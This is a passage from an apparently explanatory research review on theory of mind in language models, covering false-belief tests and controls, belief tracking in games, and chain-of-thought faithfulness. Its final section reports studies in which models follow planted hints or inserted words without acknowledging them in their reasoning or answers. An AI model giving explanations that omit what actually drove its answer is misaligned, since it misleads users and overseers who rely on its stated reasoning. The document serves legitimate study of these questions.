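When the sentence uses "thinks", accuracy is 38 points higher for false beliefs and 28 points lower for true beliefs. Most of the apparent gain therefore comes from a general shift towards answering "garage", whether or not David saw the move. Later training models to follow instructions and give preferred answers markedly improved the result for the sentence about where David goes when he has missed the move, but it did not remove the effect of "thinks".

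A false-belief question also requires the model to follow the plot. As a control, Rivière and colleagues asked where the object was at the start and at the end, who first placed it, and who moved it. The 13-billion-parameter model generally learned to answer these factual questions earlier than the belief questions, and its final accuracy on them was higher. We would expect this order if tracking beliefs builds on tracking events, but the factual questions may simply be easier.

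Two of the controls gave odd results. The model could say who had moved the object, but it favoured the mover's name again when the researchers asked who had put the object in its original place. When the final sentence was about what Marta thinks, the model tended to give the garage, though she had moved the wine to the fridge herself. It made this mistake more often when David had missed the move, as if it were attributing his ignorance to her. Ullman's last alteration was also to ask about the mover, and this model tended to get that question wrong even though it was among the best of 41 on the standard question.

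If the model kept a separate record for each character, changing what David saw should not have changed the belief it attributed to Marta. Rivière and colleagues suggest that the model may have several overlapping sensitivities instead of one ability. That fits the results better than either full belief tracking or a single shortcut, at least for this model.

### Whether reasoning models are more robust

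Reasoning models might cope better with altered stories because they can write out who saw what before they answer. Two studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about this.

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 mini, and Claude with its reasoning switched on and off. On standard false-belief stories, nearly every answer was right. Ullman's altered stories had been public for years, so the researchers wrote new ones on the same principles, such as one about a see-through shoe box that holds toys but is labelled "nike shoes". They scored both answers and explanations on seven of the eight alterations. On five of these, Claude got full marks with reasoning and 70% without it.

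Every model failed the remaining two alterations, except that GPT-5 got half marks on one of them. Adu leaves a flower in a transparent bag, or on top of a chest, and Lin moves it to another visible place while Adu is out. Since Adu can see the flower when he walks back in, the expected answer is its new place. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models fail because they cannot picture the room. The wording of the stories may also be at fault. In each, the model is told that Adu "doesn't know what happened in the room" and then asked where he will look. A person could reasonably take this as a question about where Adu expects the flower to be as he comes in. The failures are hard to interpret because there is only one story per alteration and there are no human answers for comparison.

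In the summary of its reasoning about the flower on the chest, Claude describes the story as a classic false-belief task and concludes that Adu will look where he left the flower. Such text may not show how a model reached its answer, but this wording suggests a newer shortcut, in which the model recognises the type of puzzle and gives the answer that usually goes with it.

Benchmark results from Kim and colleagues (2025), which de Haan and colleagues reprint in support of their view, show signs of the same thing. On a reworded set of object-moving stories, o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 62.5% on false beliefs and 65.5% on true ones at low reasoning effort. At high effort it scored 99.5% and 28.5%. The average was 64% both times, so the extra reasoning only moved its answers towards false belief. A test with only false-belief stories would have shown a 37-point improvement.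 The larger o1 improved overall with more effort, from about 68% to 73%, but still got fewer than half of the true-belief questions right.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) is less favourable to reasoning. It compares reasoning and ordinary models on three benchmarks. HiToM has stories with up to four nested beliefs, such as "where does Ann think Bob thinks Carl thinks Dee thinks the pumpkin is?" ToMATO has questions about the thoughts and feelings of people in conversation, with at most two levels of nesting, and ToMBench covers many kinds of mental state. The figures below are percentages correct, first for the ordinary model and then for the reasoning model.

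| Benchmark | GPT-4o / o3 | DeepSeek V3 / R1 | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off / on | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off / on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 60.7 / 74.7 | 69.4 / 54.9 | 55.8 / 48.1 | 58.6 / 68.0 |
| ToMATO | 82.2 / 81.7 | 78.2 / 74.9 | 70.5 / 64.8 | 73.2 / 71.4 |
| ToMBench | 79.7 / 81.8 | 76.3 / 80.1 | 67.4 / 72.9 | 75.4 / 77.5 |

Reasoning helped every pair on ToMBench and hurt every pair on ToMATO, sometimes by very little. On HiToM the results were mixed.

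Part of the disagreement comes from how many nested beliefs the questions involve. The questions about De Haan's altered stories, where reasoning helped Claude, involve a single belief. On single-belief questions in HiToM, the reasoning model did better in all four pairs, with DeepSeek R1 beating V3 by 76% to 65%. With two nested beliefs, the reasoning model did better in two pairs and worse in the other two. With four, R1 fell to 20% while V3 stayed at 61%. The number of nested beliefs doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because o3 did better than GPT-4o even with four, and the reasoning model did worse in every pair on ToMATO, which has at most two.

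Gong and colleagues attribute the losses to models reasoning for too long. R1's errors on HiToM cluster in replies of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, and o3's accuracy on the benchmark fell from 83.8% at the lowest effort setting to 69.3% at the highest. When they stopped Qwen3-8B after 1,500 tokens of reasoning and made it answer, its accuracy rose from 48.1% to 70.6%.

Some of the errors may simply have occurred because replies were cut off before the model answered. The study's standard settings capped output at 2,048 tokens wherever the cap was adjustable. English text has roughly four or five characters per token, so a reply would hit the cap at about 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which is where R1's errors cluster. Forcing an answer at 1,500 tokens would prevent any such cutoffs, so it could help even if long reasoning did no harm in itself. The cap may not explain all of the effect, but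 repeating the test with a much higher cap would be an easy way to find out.

The answer options, of which HiToM offers up to fifteen, also affected scores. Removing them raised R1's score from 54.9% to 69.1% but lowered that of Qwen3-8B without reasoning from 55.7% to 51.0%. Gong and colleagues found reasoning texts in which a model went back and forth trying to justify one option or another, while the same model without options worked through the events in order. Their results also give de Haan's view some support, because asking DeepSeek V3, an ordinary model, to reason step by step raised its HiToM score from 66.5% to 72.3%.

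A moderate amount of written reasoning probably makes models more reliable at answering a question about a single belief after a simple story. This doesn't show that a reasoning model keeps a better internal record of beliefs, since it can take the answer from its written reasoning. There is little evidence on the newest systems. The latest OpenAI model in either study is GPT-5, from August 2025, and standard stories are now too easy to reveal differences between such models.

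Asking a model to predict another player's move can improve its results even when the prediction is wrong. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models play games against a computer opponent, which mainly tests whether models act on beliefs rather than state them. In one game, the model is an employee who decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. In some runs, the researchers first asked the model to predict the employer's move, then used the choice that fitted the prediction. All three models that played both with and without this step earned more with it, but only GPT-4.1 predicted better than chance. Gemini 2.0 Flash predicted worse than chance, yet its average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4. Groups of players that switched choices more often also earned more, so the step may have helped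 partly by breaking up repetitive play.

### Asking for all the beliefs in a story

A single question tests only one of the many beliefs a story implies. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model correctly answers that Bob will look in the box, but when asked to list everyone's beliefs, it also states that Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is in the basket. Bob did not see the move, so he should expect Alice to think the ball is still in the box.

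Their benchmark asks for such a list for 895 short stories taken from ToMBench. In the first stage the model writes down the facts of the story and what each character believes, including beliefs about other people's beliefs. In the second it receives a reference list and labels each of the 22,343 entries in seven ways:

- how many beliefs are nested in it
- whether it is true
- whether it is private, shared or public
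- whether the story states it or only implies it
- what it is about
- how the character came by it
- whether anything special, such as deception, affects it

The first stage is scored by F₁, which combines *precision*, the share of the model's entries that match the reference, with *recall*, the share of reference entries that the model found:

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

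If a model writes 20 entries and 12 of them match entries in a 25-entry reference, its precision is 0.60, its recall is 0.48 and its F₁ is about 0.53. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the nine models scored in this stage, averaged an F₁ of 0.62. Models recovered the plain facts of a story more reliably than who believed them. In the second stage, the best overall accuracy was 86%, but no model scored above 75% at judging whether a belief was private, shared or public. Both results suggest models have trouble working out which characters have which information.

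Bawatneh and colleagues then compared the lists with ToMBench's ordinary questions about the same stories. Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, came second of nine on the lists and last on the questions. Sometimes a model answered every question about a story correctly but listed a character as knowing about an event that happened while she was absent.

Those cases show that a right answer does not guarantee a consistent account of the story. But models that write better lists generally do answer better, and the overall mismatch between the two scores depends heavily on Gemma. The rank correlation between the scores, which would be 1 if both put the models in the same order, is 0.40 for all nine models and 0.81 without Gemma.

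The absolute scores should also be treated with caution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists. The researchers chose it because it came closest to human annotators on 21 trial stories, but its F₁ against them was only 0.73, so some apparent errors may be faults in the reference lists. GPT-5 judged whether two entries meant the same thing and agreed with people 88% of the time. When Llama 3.3 judged instead, F₁ rose by 14 to 19 points, though the models' ranking barely changed.

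Bawatneh and colleagues present the benchmark as a way to inspect the mental-state representations behind a model's answers. But a belief list is a longer set of attribution answers, written in response to a different prompt. Nothing ensures that the model used those beliefs, or anything like them, when it answered the question about Bob. Asking for a list may itself cause errors, or lead the model to work out correct entries it would not otherwise have worked out. The lists are still useful for catching inconsistencies that a single question would miss.

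### The controls a question test needs

Together these studies suggest what a test should include before its score counts for much. For Anna and the cup, the controls would be:

- **Two competing values.** The story mentions blue and red equally often, so that neither colour wins by frequency or because the other is missing.
- **Randomised order.** Blue comes first in half the stories and last in the other half, and the same goes for red. This catches models that name the first or the latest colour.
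- **True-belief versions.** Anna sometimes watches the repainting. A model that always ascribes a false belief then scores 100% on one half of the test and 0% on the other.
- **New stories.** Researchers write them for the test and vary how Anna learns things as well as the names and objects. She might see the cup through a window, or Ben might phone her.
- **Questions about Ben and about the cup.** A model that gives Anna's belief to everybody fails the first, and one that has lost track of the plot fails the second.
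- **Two wordings.** One question uses "thinks" and another asks what Anna will say or which cup she will look for.

A model should get credit for a set of stories only if it answers all of them correctly, as in Kosinski's final version. Otherwise it could make up for failing the true-belief stories by doing well on the others. People should take the same test, since even they got about one in six of the wine stories and their companion stories wrong.

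None of the studies above combines all of these controls. A model that passed a test that did would almost certainly not be using any of the simple rules in Ullman's table. It could still be using a combination of more elaborate rules, and no finite set of stories can rule out every such combination. Passing would also not show whether the model had worked out Anna's belief while reading or only when asked, or whether it would use that belief for anything other than answering the question.

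A wrong answer is also ambiguous. OLMo 2 might have no record of what Marta knows, or it might have one that the word "thinks" overrides in the final answer. Asking more questions about Marta would not easily distinguish these cases, but a probe of the activations might find the record even when the answer is wrong.

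## Tests that make the model act on what someone else believes

If a model has inferred that Anna thinks the cup is blue, it should be able to use her belief as well as report it. For instance, if she is about to look for a blue cup, the model should predict that telling her about the repainting would help. Researchers use *explicit attribution* to mean saying what an agent believes, and *applied attribution* to mean using that belief to predict or choose an action. Wimmer and Perner tested both in children by asking where a mistaken character would send a rival. Language models are often much better at explicit attribution.

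### One story, three questions

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, wrote 1,147 two-sentence stories to measure the difference. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The story doesn't use words like "sees" or "thinks", so the model has to infer that Mary cannot look into a closed can. It then answers three questions, each with two options:

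- **Awareness:** Is Mary likely to know that the chips are mouldy?
- **Behaviour:** Will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
- **Judgement:** Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable?

The awareness question requires explicit attribution and the other two require applied attribution. The right answers are that she doesn't know, that she will pay, and that paying was reasonable. These are some of the percentages correct among the 21 models tested, where guessing would give 50%:

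| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

GPT-4o's score of 15% is far below the 50% expected from guessing on a two-option question. It nearly always called the character's action unreasonable, as if she had known what the reader knows. Written reasoning didn't reliably prevent this mistake. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. When told to think step by step, GPT-4o reasoned about what the neighbour would do "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake, and concluded that he would call animal control.

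The character is unaware in every story, so a model that always answered "no" would score 100% on awareness. Llama 3.2 with one billion weights scored 91.8%, while the version with three billion scored only 62.1%. The smaller model's score therefore looks more like a habit of answering "no" than an ability to infer what the character knows. SimpleToM has no companion stories in which Mary does know about the mould, so we can't tell how much of the larger models' success comes from the same habit.

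### How much of the gap researchers can close

In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested whether models that fail the applied questions could do better with help. They gave SimpleToM to three fairly small models. Llama 3.1 8B recognised the characters' mental states 99.4% of the time, but it predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time and got only 26.2% of the judgements right. Its average of 51.5% could be mistaken for guessing, although it was almost always right about mental states and usually wrong about behaviour and judgements.

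The exact size of the gap depends on the testing method. Gu and colleagues had measured the same model at 88.1%, 38.5% and 54.6%. Their results may differ because they had models write an answer, whereas Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answer options.

They consider two hypotheses. The model may lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a mental state to a behaviour (*missing capacity*), or it may have the relevant social knowledge but not apply it consistently in ordinary use (*unused competence*).

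The researchers first used a reminder that Gu and colleagues had introduced. The model answers the awareness question, and the researchers copy that question and the model's answer into the prompt before asking about behaviour. This raised Llama's behaviour score from 28.9% to 63.2%. They then added *test-time training*, in which the model briefly trains on an answered example before each test question. The training adjusts some extra weights attached to the network in three small steps, and the researchers reset those weights afterwards. The combination reached 69.7%, while training without the reminder reached 37.1%, so most of the gain came from the reminder.

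These results are better explained by an ability the model fails to use than by a complete lack of ability. The reminder contained only the model's own earlier answer, and with it the model more often predicted correctly what Mary would do. Still, 69.7% is a modest score when guessing gives 50%, and Llama's judgement score rose only to 33.7%.

As Saxena and colleagues acknowledge, recovery doesn't prove that the model had already encoded the knowledge. The reminder gives the model a written premise and hints that the premise matters. Test-time training goes further by supplying a correct answer. The correct behaviour in SimpleToM is always what an unaware person would do, so a single answered example might teach the model to choose the option that ignores the hidden fact. Something like this may have happened when the researchers put an answered example in the prompt instead of training on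 it. Llama's behaviour score rose to 66.0%, but its judgement score fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. If the example had taught the model to take Mary's ignorance into account, we would expect both scores to improve.

Failure to recover is also ambiguous. On another benchmark, OpenToM, test-time training left Qwen 2.5's accuracy at 40.5%, but adding examples with answers to the prompt raised it to 60.4%. A researcher who had tried only the training could have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't do better.

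The best evidence for a missing capacity comes from DynToM, a benchmark about how people's mental states change over five scenes. Saxena and colleagues gave models a correct table of the character's beliefs, emotions, intentions and actions in each scene. On questions with seven or eight options, Llama's accuracy rose only from 19.7% without the table to 22.0% with it. Presenting the table differently might have helped more, but Llama's low accuracy doesn't seem to be only a failure to retrieve the character's mental states.

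### Predicting a move and responding to it

The applied questions in SimpleToM are still about somebody else. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that researchers should test whether a model adapts its own behaviour to the people it deals with. They call the ability to predict others *literal* theory of mind and the ability to respond well to them *functional* theory of mind. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the difference between the two a knowing-doing gap.

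The simplest of Riemer and colleagues' tests is 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent who makes the same move every time. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. They measure functional theory of mind by *regret*, the number of points a player loses by not playing the best response:

regret per round = (best possible score − actual score) ÷ number of rounds.

Against an opponent who always plays Rock, the best response earns one point per round. Choosing at random averages zero points, so its regret is 1.0 per round.

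Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters predicted the opponent's next move correctly 96.8% of the time. Its regret was 0.971, almost the same as for random play, but would have been 0.048 if it had played the best response to its own predictions. A simple program that learned from counts of past moves had a regret of 0.083.

This clearly shows that a model's predictions need not guide its actions. But it is weak evidence about beliefs, because a model can predict the opponent's next move by repeating the last one. Riemer and colleagues say explicitly that they care about behaviour, not about whether a model represents the other player. Some of the failure may also have little to do with other minds. When they told the newer Llama 3 the opponent's next move, so that it only had to pick the winning move, its regret was still 0.238.

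A model can also act better than its stated predictions would suggest. A small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek R1 had a regret of only 0.074 against the same kind of opponent, but it predicted the opponent's moves correctly only 63.7% of the time. Following those predictions would have given a regret of 0.544. So a model that describes another player poorly may still be using information about that player. The reasoning model's success was narrow, though, and its regret rose to 0.906 against an opponent who reacted to its previous moves.

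### Ask, tell or pass

Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test*, designed a game in which the right action depends much more directly on who knows what. The model plays A, who is teamed with B against C and D. It reads a short account of people entering and leaving a room and moving objects between containers. Players outside the room know who comes and goes but not what happens inside. The model then learns which player will have to name the contents of one container, with a correct answer earning that player's team a point. Before that player answers, the model can ask somebody what is in a container or tell somebody what is in one, and either action loses half a point. It can also pass without a penalty.

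Suppose B puts an apple in a bag and leaves, D swaps the apple for a ball, and B then has to say what is in the bag. The model should tell B about the ball. If nobody has touched the bag, B will answer correctly without help, so the model should pass rather than tell B anything.

The game tests four distinctions:

- **Self-knowledge:** Does the model know what is in the container, or did it leave while others were still inside? In the second case it should ask B.
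- **Teammate knowledge:** Is B still in the room, or did B leave before somebody changed the contents?
- **True or false belief:** B has left either way. Is what B believes about the container still true?
- **Teammate or opponent:** Would the information help B, or would it help C or D?

Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024 on 26 scenarios, with ten versions of each. A model that always chose the same one of the two plausible actions would score 50% on each distinction. Ten people played each scenario once and did well on all four distinctions. They came from Slack channels about AI alignment, and Ackerman suspects they were brighter and more attentive than average, so their results mainly show that the scenarios are clear enough to solve. A search of about 4.6 trillion words and word pieces of public training text found few or no matches for the game's distinctive phrases, so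 the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers.

The most informative results come from models that had to give their action immediately, because a model that reasons in writing first can base its action on what it has just written about B. If a model starts its reply with "Tell", any information about B that affected the choice had to be in its activations. Success without written reasoning is therefore stronger evidence of internal tracking, though the information might still be something cruder than a belief.

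According to Ackerman, recent models reach human-level performance at modelling others in this way, while those older than GPT-5 do no better than chance. The detailed scores are more mixed. Ackerman reports them for seven of the more successful models, all answering without written reasoning:

| Model | Teammate knowledge | True or false belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-chat | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.3% | 60.0% |
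| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 90.0% | 63.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.7% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 83.3% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.7% | 53.3% |

GPT-4o is older than GPT-5 but did well on teammate knowledge, so the cut-off is not as sharp as Ackerman suggests. More importantly, a model would produce the pattern in six of the seven rows if it simply told B the contents whenever B was outside the room. It would score 100% in the first column and 50% in the second. In one scenario, B and C see an orange go into the bag, then they leave, and nobody touches it afterwards. Claude Opus 4.6 told B about the orange anyway. When it reasoned in writing, it noted that B had seen the orange, and it passed.

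Only GPT-5.2-chat did well enough on both to make this rule an implausible explanation. Some scenarios also move the object and then move it back, which makes B's belief false and then true again, so telling B whenever something has moved would not work either. These results are good behavioural evidence that at least one model can track something very like another player's belief without writing it down.

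Ackerman then made the scenarios harder in two ways. Adding irrelevant events had small and inconsistent effects on models that answered immediately. Adding changes in what somebody knew or believed, with the number of events held constant, made those models perform worse. We would expect this if the models were updating a record of each player's knowledge. It could also happen if the extra changes made the object harder to follow, so Ackerman reasonably calls the evidence suggestive.

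### Knowing that you may have missed something

Without written reasoning, none of the models did notably better than chance on self-knowledge. In one scenario, C puts an apple in the box and the model's player leaves while the other three stay. GPT-5 chose to pass when it had to answer immediately. When it could reason first, it worked out that the others might have moved the apple, so it asked B. With written reasoning, several recent models matched the human players. Success was more common when a model referred to itself as "I" in its reasoning than when it used "you", although some models that used "I" very often still kept claiming that they knew the answer.

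Passing may be a reasonable choice under the game's scoring. Asking B leads to a correct answer but loses half a point, for a total of 0.5. Passing earns *p* points on average, where *p* is the chance that the apple is still in the box. So a model that thinks the apple has probably stayed where it was should pass, even if it knows it can't be sure.

Ackerman also asked the models directly whether they knew for certain what was in the container, so they had no penalty to weigh. They still averaged only 61.5%, and both GPT-5.2-chat and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.5%. So these two models failed to recognise their own ignorance both when they answered and when they acted.

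That doesn't show that models are generally worse at representing themselves than others. When B has a false belief, the model has read about the change B missed. But when the model's own player leaves, the story omits what happens next, so the model has to consider events it hasn't read about. It may just be assuming that the text describes everything that happened. A fairer comparison would have B leave too and ask the model whether B can be certain, again without describing any change. The "self" in this task is also a character in a game, so a model that fails the task isn't necessarily misreporting its own activations.

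### Handing the model the mental states

The models might have failed because they didn't understand the game. To check, Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed and kept the rules the same. In a separate test, Ackerman kept the story but asked questions about it instead of asking for an action. The averages for the more capable models, again without written reasoning, were:

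| | Action, from the story | Action, from the list | Answer to a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | 53.2% | 91.9% | 61.5% |
| Teammate knowledge | 89.3% | 98.1% | 95.0% |
| True or false belief | 64.3% | 97.4% | 99.7% (false beliefs only) |

The list almost eliminated the errors about the teammate, so these models could choose the right action from a stated belief. They could also usually say what the teammate believed. But they lacked a way to get from the story to the action without an intermediate statement. Ackerman concludes that the models are weak at tracking knowledge and belief in a form they can use to make decisions.

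The self-knowledge result needs more caution because the list contained most of the answer. It included what the container held when the model's player left, along with the sentence "Things can happen while you are out of the room".

By contrast, the seven weakest models still available averaged 42.9% on true or false belief with the story and only 50.2% with the list, even though they named the teammate's false belief correctly 78.6% of the time. Most of them seem to miss the step from a belief to a useful action. The same gap between answers and actions can therefore have different causes in different models.

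### One model of the mind, used in both directions

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) propose a different test in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*. They argue that someone with a theory of mind has a causal model of how beliefs and desires produce actions. They should be able to use the same model to predict an action from a belief and to infer a belief from an action, even in unfamiliar settings.

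In the first setting, Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. If he likes apples, dislikes oranges, and thinks the box has only oranges and the basket has apples, he should cross the room. The researchers tested every combination of his beliefs, his tastes and the actual contents, for a total of 243 cases. GPT-4o's predictions matched a rule-based model of human reasoning better than they matched simpler versions that left out beliefs, desires or effort.

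They then rewrote each case so that Jason had to choose between a film starting in 5 minutes and one starting in 90 minutes. The logical structure was the same, with film genres in place of fruit and waiting in place of walking. The correlation between GPT-4o's predictions in the two settings was only 0.48. When it inferred mental states from actions, the correlation was 0.78 for beliefs but only 0.18 for desires.

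To test whether predictions and explanations fitted together, Muchovej and colleagues used Bayes' rule, which in this case amounts to

P(belief | action, desire) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief).

The first term on the right comes from GPT-4o's own predictions. If it predicts that Jason will cross the room only when he thinks the box has nothing but oranges, then on seeing him cross, it should infer that he believes this about the box. A more lenient test accepted any inferred mental state from which GPT-4o would predict the observed action. GPT-4o fell short on both tests in both settings.

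GPT-4o's results are evidence against it having a single shared record of the other person's belief, or at least against it using one reliably. They don't justify the conclusion that its predictions and inferences were *unrelated*, which is a stronger claim than that they were inconsistent. The researchers also did not test people on the two settings. A person might treat a 50-step walk and an 85-minute wait quite differently, so even human answers might not correlate perfectly. They tested only GPT-4o, in a version from May 2024, and newer models may do better.

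### Why answers and actions come apart

When a model correctly says what somebody believes and then acts as if it didn't know, one explanation is that its answer came from a shortcut and it never represented the belief. This is a serious possibility for SimpleToM, where "no" is always the right answer about awareness. It is also possible for the 99.7% score in Ackerman's game, which covers only false beliefs, because a model could often answer correctly by naming the first object that went into the container.

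The other explanation is that the model represents the belief but the representation doesn't affect its choice of action. The choice may instead depend on something else, such as the fact that the chips are mouldy or a tendency to share information with teammates. Ackerman found that written reasoning helped most when the right move was to withhold information, which suggests that a strong default response was part of the problem.

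It is hard to tell these explanations apart using reminders and lists. The sentence "Mary is not aware of the mould" is equally useful to a model whether it first wrote it by tracking Mary's knowledge or by habitually answering "no". If the reminder improves the model's prediction, that shows the model can use a belief stated in text, but not that it represented Mary's belief before writing it down.

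The question itself may also make the difference. When asked what B believes, a model may work it out from the story and form a good representation of it. If the model only has to choose an action, nothing in the prompt directs it to B's beliefs, so it may never work them out. One of Riemer and colleagues' results partly fits this explanation. When Llama 3 had to predict the opponent's move in Rock, Paper, Scissors before choosing its own, its regret fell from 0.444 to 0.256, though the same step did not help in one of the two other games they tried.

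A model can fail these tests for reasons unrelated to whether it attributes beliefs to others. In *Belief Without Behavior*, Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026) put small models that process both images and text in a simulated room, where one agent had to guide or mislead another about which box held a reward. Most of the models could not produce movements and gaze that pointed consistently in one direction, so their poor results are very little evidence about whether they represented the other agent's beliefs.

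It seems most plausible that the more capable models in Ackerman's tests can work out B's belief when asked but often don't have it in a usable form when they choose an action. For the small models on SimpleToM, the empty-answer explanation is harder to rule out. Comparing stated beliefs with actions in other settings, as researchers have done in a simple grid world, can narrow the possibilities, but the explanations differ most in their predictions about activations. If the answer was empty, no activation pattern should track B's belief while the model decides whether to tell or pass. If the belief is present but unused, there should be such a pattern, and changing it should not change the decision.

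## Experiments on whether stated reasoning shows how the answer was reached

Researchers call the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer a *chain of thought*. If it reliably showed how the model reached its answer, we could learn how models handle other minds largely by reading it. Researchers have tested whether it does since at least 2023, mostly on questions unrelated to other minds, and have found that models often leave out something that affected the answer.

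### Reasoning before the answer and explanations after it

A chain of thought can help cause a model's answer, while an explanation written afterwards can at most describe what caused it. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes *causal* faithfulness, where the answer depends on the written reasoning, from *explanatory* faithfulness, where the text correctly describes what determined the answer.

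A stated argument can help cause an answer and still leave out other causes. Suppose a model leans towards "blue" because the story mentions blue first, and therefore writes an argument about Anna's absence. Deleting the argument might well change the answer, which would show that the argument was a cause. But the argument doesn't mention the order of the colours, which helped produce both the argument and the answer. Barez and colleagues count such an omission as a failure of *completeness*. They also require sound steps and a causal link to the answer. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) reports that they found current chain-of-thought methods often fail all three requirements.

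### Adding a hint

The best-known test resembles Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment, with a hint in place of the stockings' position:

1. Researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again, adding a hint that favours a different option, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A".
3. If the model now answers A, the hint probably caused the change, because nothing else in the prompt is different.
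4. They check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues used this kind of test in 2023 on models told to reason step by step, and Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used it in 2025 on reasoning models. Both found that models often followed the hint without mentioning it, according to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026).

Newer models may mention a hint in their reasoning but not in their answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. The figures for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale were 97.8% and 5.3%. Someone who read only the answers would have concluded that these models almost never acknowledged the hint. The comparison was exploratory, and the figures depend on the classifier used to identify acknowledgements. A model can also mention a hint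 without stating that the hint affected its answer.

A model's failure to mention a hint is easier to interpret when the hint is wrong. In *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, every Claude model tested was more likely to acknowledge a hint it had followed if the hint was wrong, as were twenty other models. One plausible reason is that a model given a correct hint can often find a genuine argument for the answer, so mentioning the hint is less necessary. There were often few examples with correct hints, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

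### Inserting one word

A hint test covers only cases where the hint changed the answer. A model that mentioned every hint it saw would get a perfect score, even if most of the hints had no effect on its answers. Cheah and colleagues use a measure that also penalises mentioning things that made no difference.

In their example, Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to say whether he did this to be helpful or to take credit. It answers "to be helpful". The researchers then insert one word, so that Jordan *secretly* stayed late, and suppose that the model switches to "take credit". The insertion is the only difference between the prompts, so it must have caused the switch. A faithful explanation would mention it, for example "doing it secretly suggests that he was hiding something". If the model still cites Jordan's generosity, or some other reason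 that ignores the word, its explanation leaves out what changed its answer.

For each pair of prompts, the researchers record two values:

- *Influence* (*I*) is 1 if the insertion changed the answer and 0 if it didn't.
- *Mention* (*M*) is 1 if the explanation of the second answer mentions the insertion and 0 if it doesn't.

The measure, called *Phi-CCT*, is the correlation between the two over the whole set of pairs:

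Phi-CCT = Corr(*I*, *M*).

It is 1 if the model mentions exactly those insertions that changed its answer, and about 0 if mentions have nothing to do with influence. Suppose 100 insertions changed the answer and 100 didn't, and the model mentions 80 of the first group and 20 of the second. Then

Phi-CCT = (80 × 80 − 20 × 20) ÷ √(100 × 100 × 100 × 100) = 0.60.

A model that mentioned 80 in each group would score 0, but it would do just as well on a test that counted only influential insertions.

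Two models with about eight billion weights, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, scored near zero before training. Cheah and colleagues then trained them by reinforcement learning, rewarding an explanation if it mentioned an influential insertion or left out one that had no influence. On inserted words, Llama's score rose to 0.536 and Qwen's to 0.404. If both kinds of error were equally common, Llama's explanations would have correctly mentioned or left out an insertion in about 77% of cases and Qwen's in about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores for inserted hints are harder to assess, because the paper gives the same pair of figures, 0.664 and 0.607, for two different kinds of training.

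The other kind of training taught the models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an inserted word had changed their answer. They became fairly good at this, but when they had to explain an answer, they often wrote that the word had not affected it. So a model may be able to tell which word mattered when asked directly and still leave it out of its explanation.

These results don't establish that the trained models learned to observe their own decisions. An outsider could guess that "secretly" might change the answer, because it is an obvious reason to suspect Jordan. To apply Nisbett and Wilson's standard, we would need to know how well another model could predict the influential words from the prompts alone. Training also transferred weakly between kinds of insertion. After training on inserted words, Llama scored only 0.178 on hints, and Qwen showed no transfer to hints. The influence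 labels came from the models as they were before training, so some of the improvement may reflect changes in the models' answers rather than better explanations.

### Changing only what Anna saw

The same design works for the cup. In the first version, Anna goes into the garden, from where she *cannot* see Ben, and Ben repaints the cup red. In the second, "cannot" becomes "can". Anna is out of the room both times and the colours come in the same order, so the last-in-the-room rule gives "blue" twice. A model that takes account of what she saw should switch to "red". For the second version there are four possible results:

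| | The explanation mentions that Anna could see Ben | It doesn't mention this |
|---|---|---|
| The answer changes to "red" | It names something that mattered | It leaves out something that mattered |
| The answer stays "blue" | It names something that made no difference | It correctly leaves this out, but the answer is wrong |

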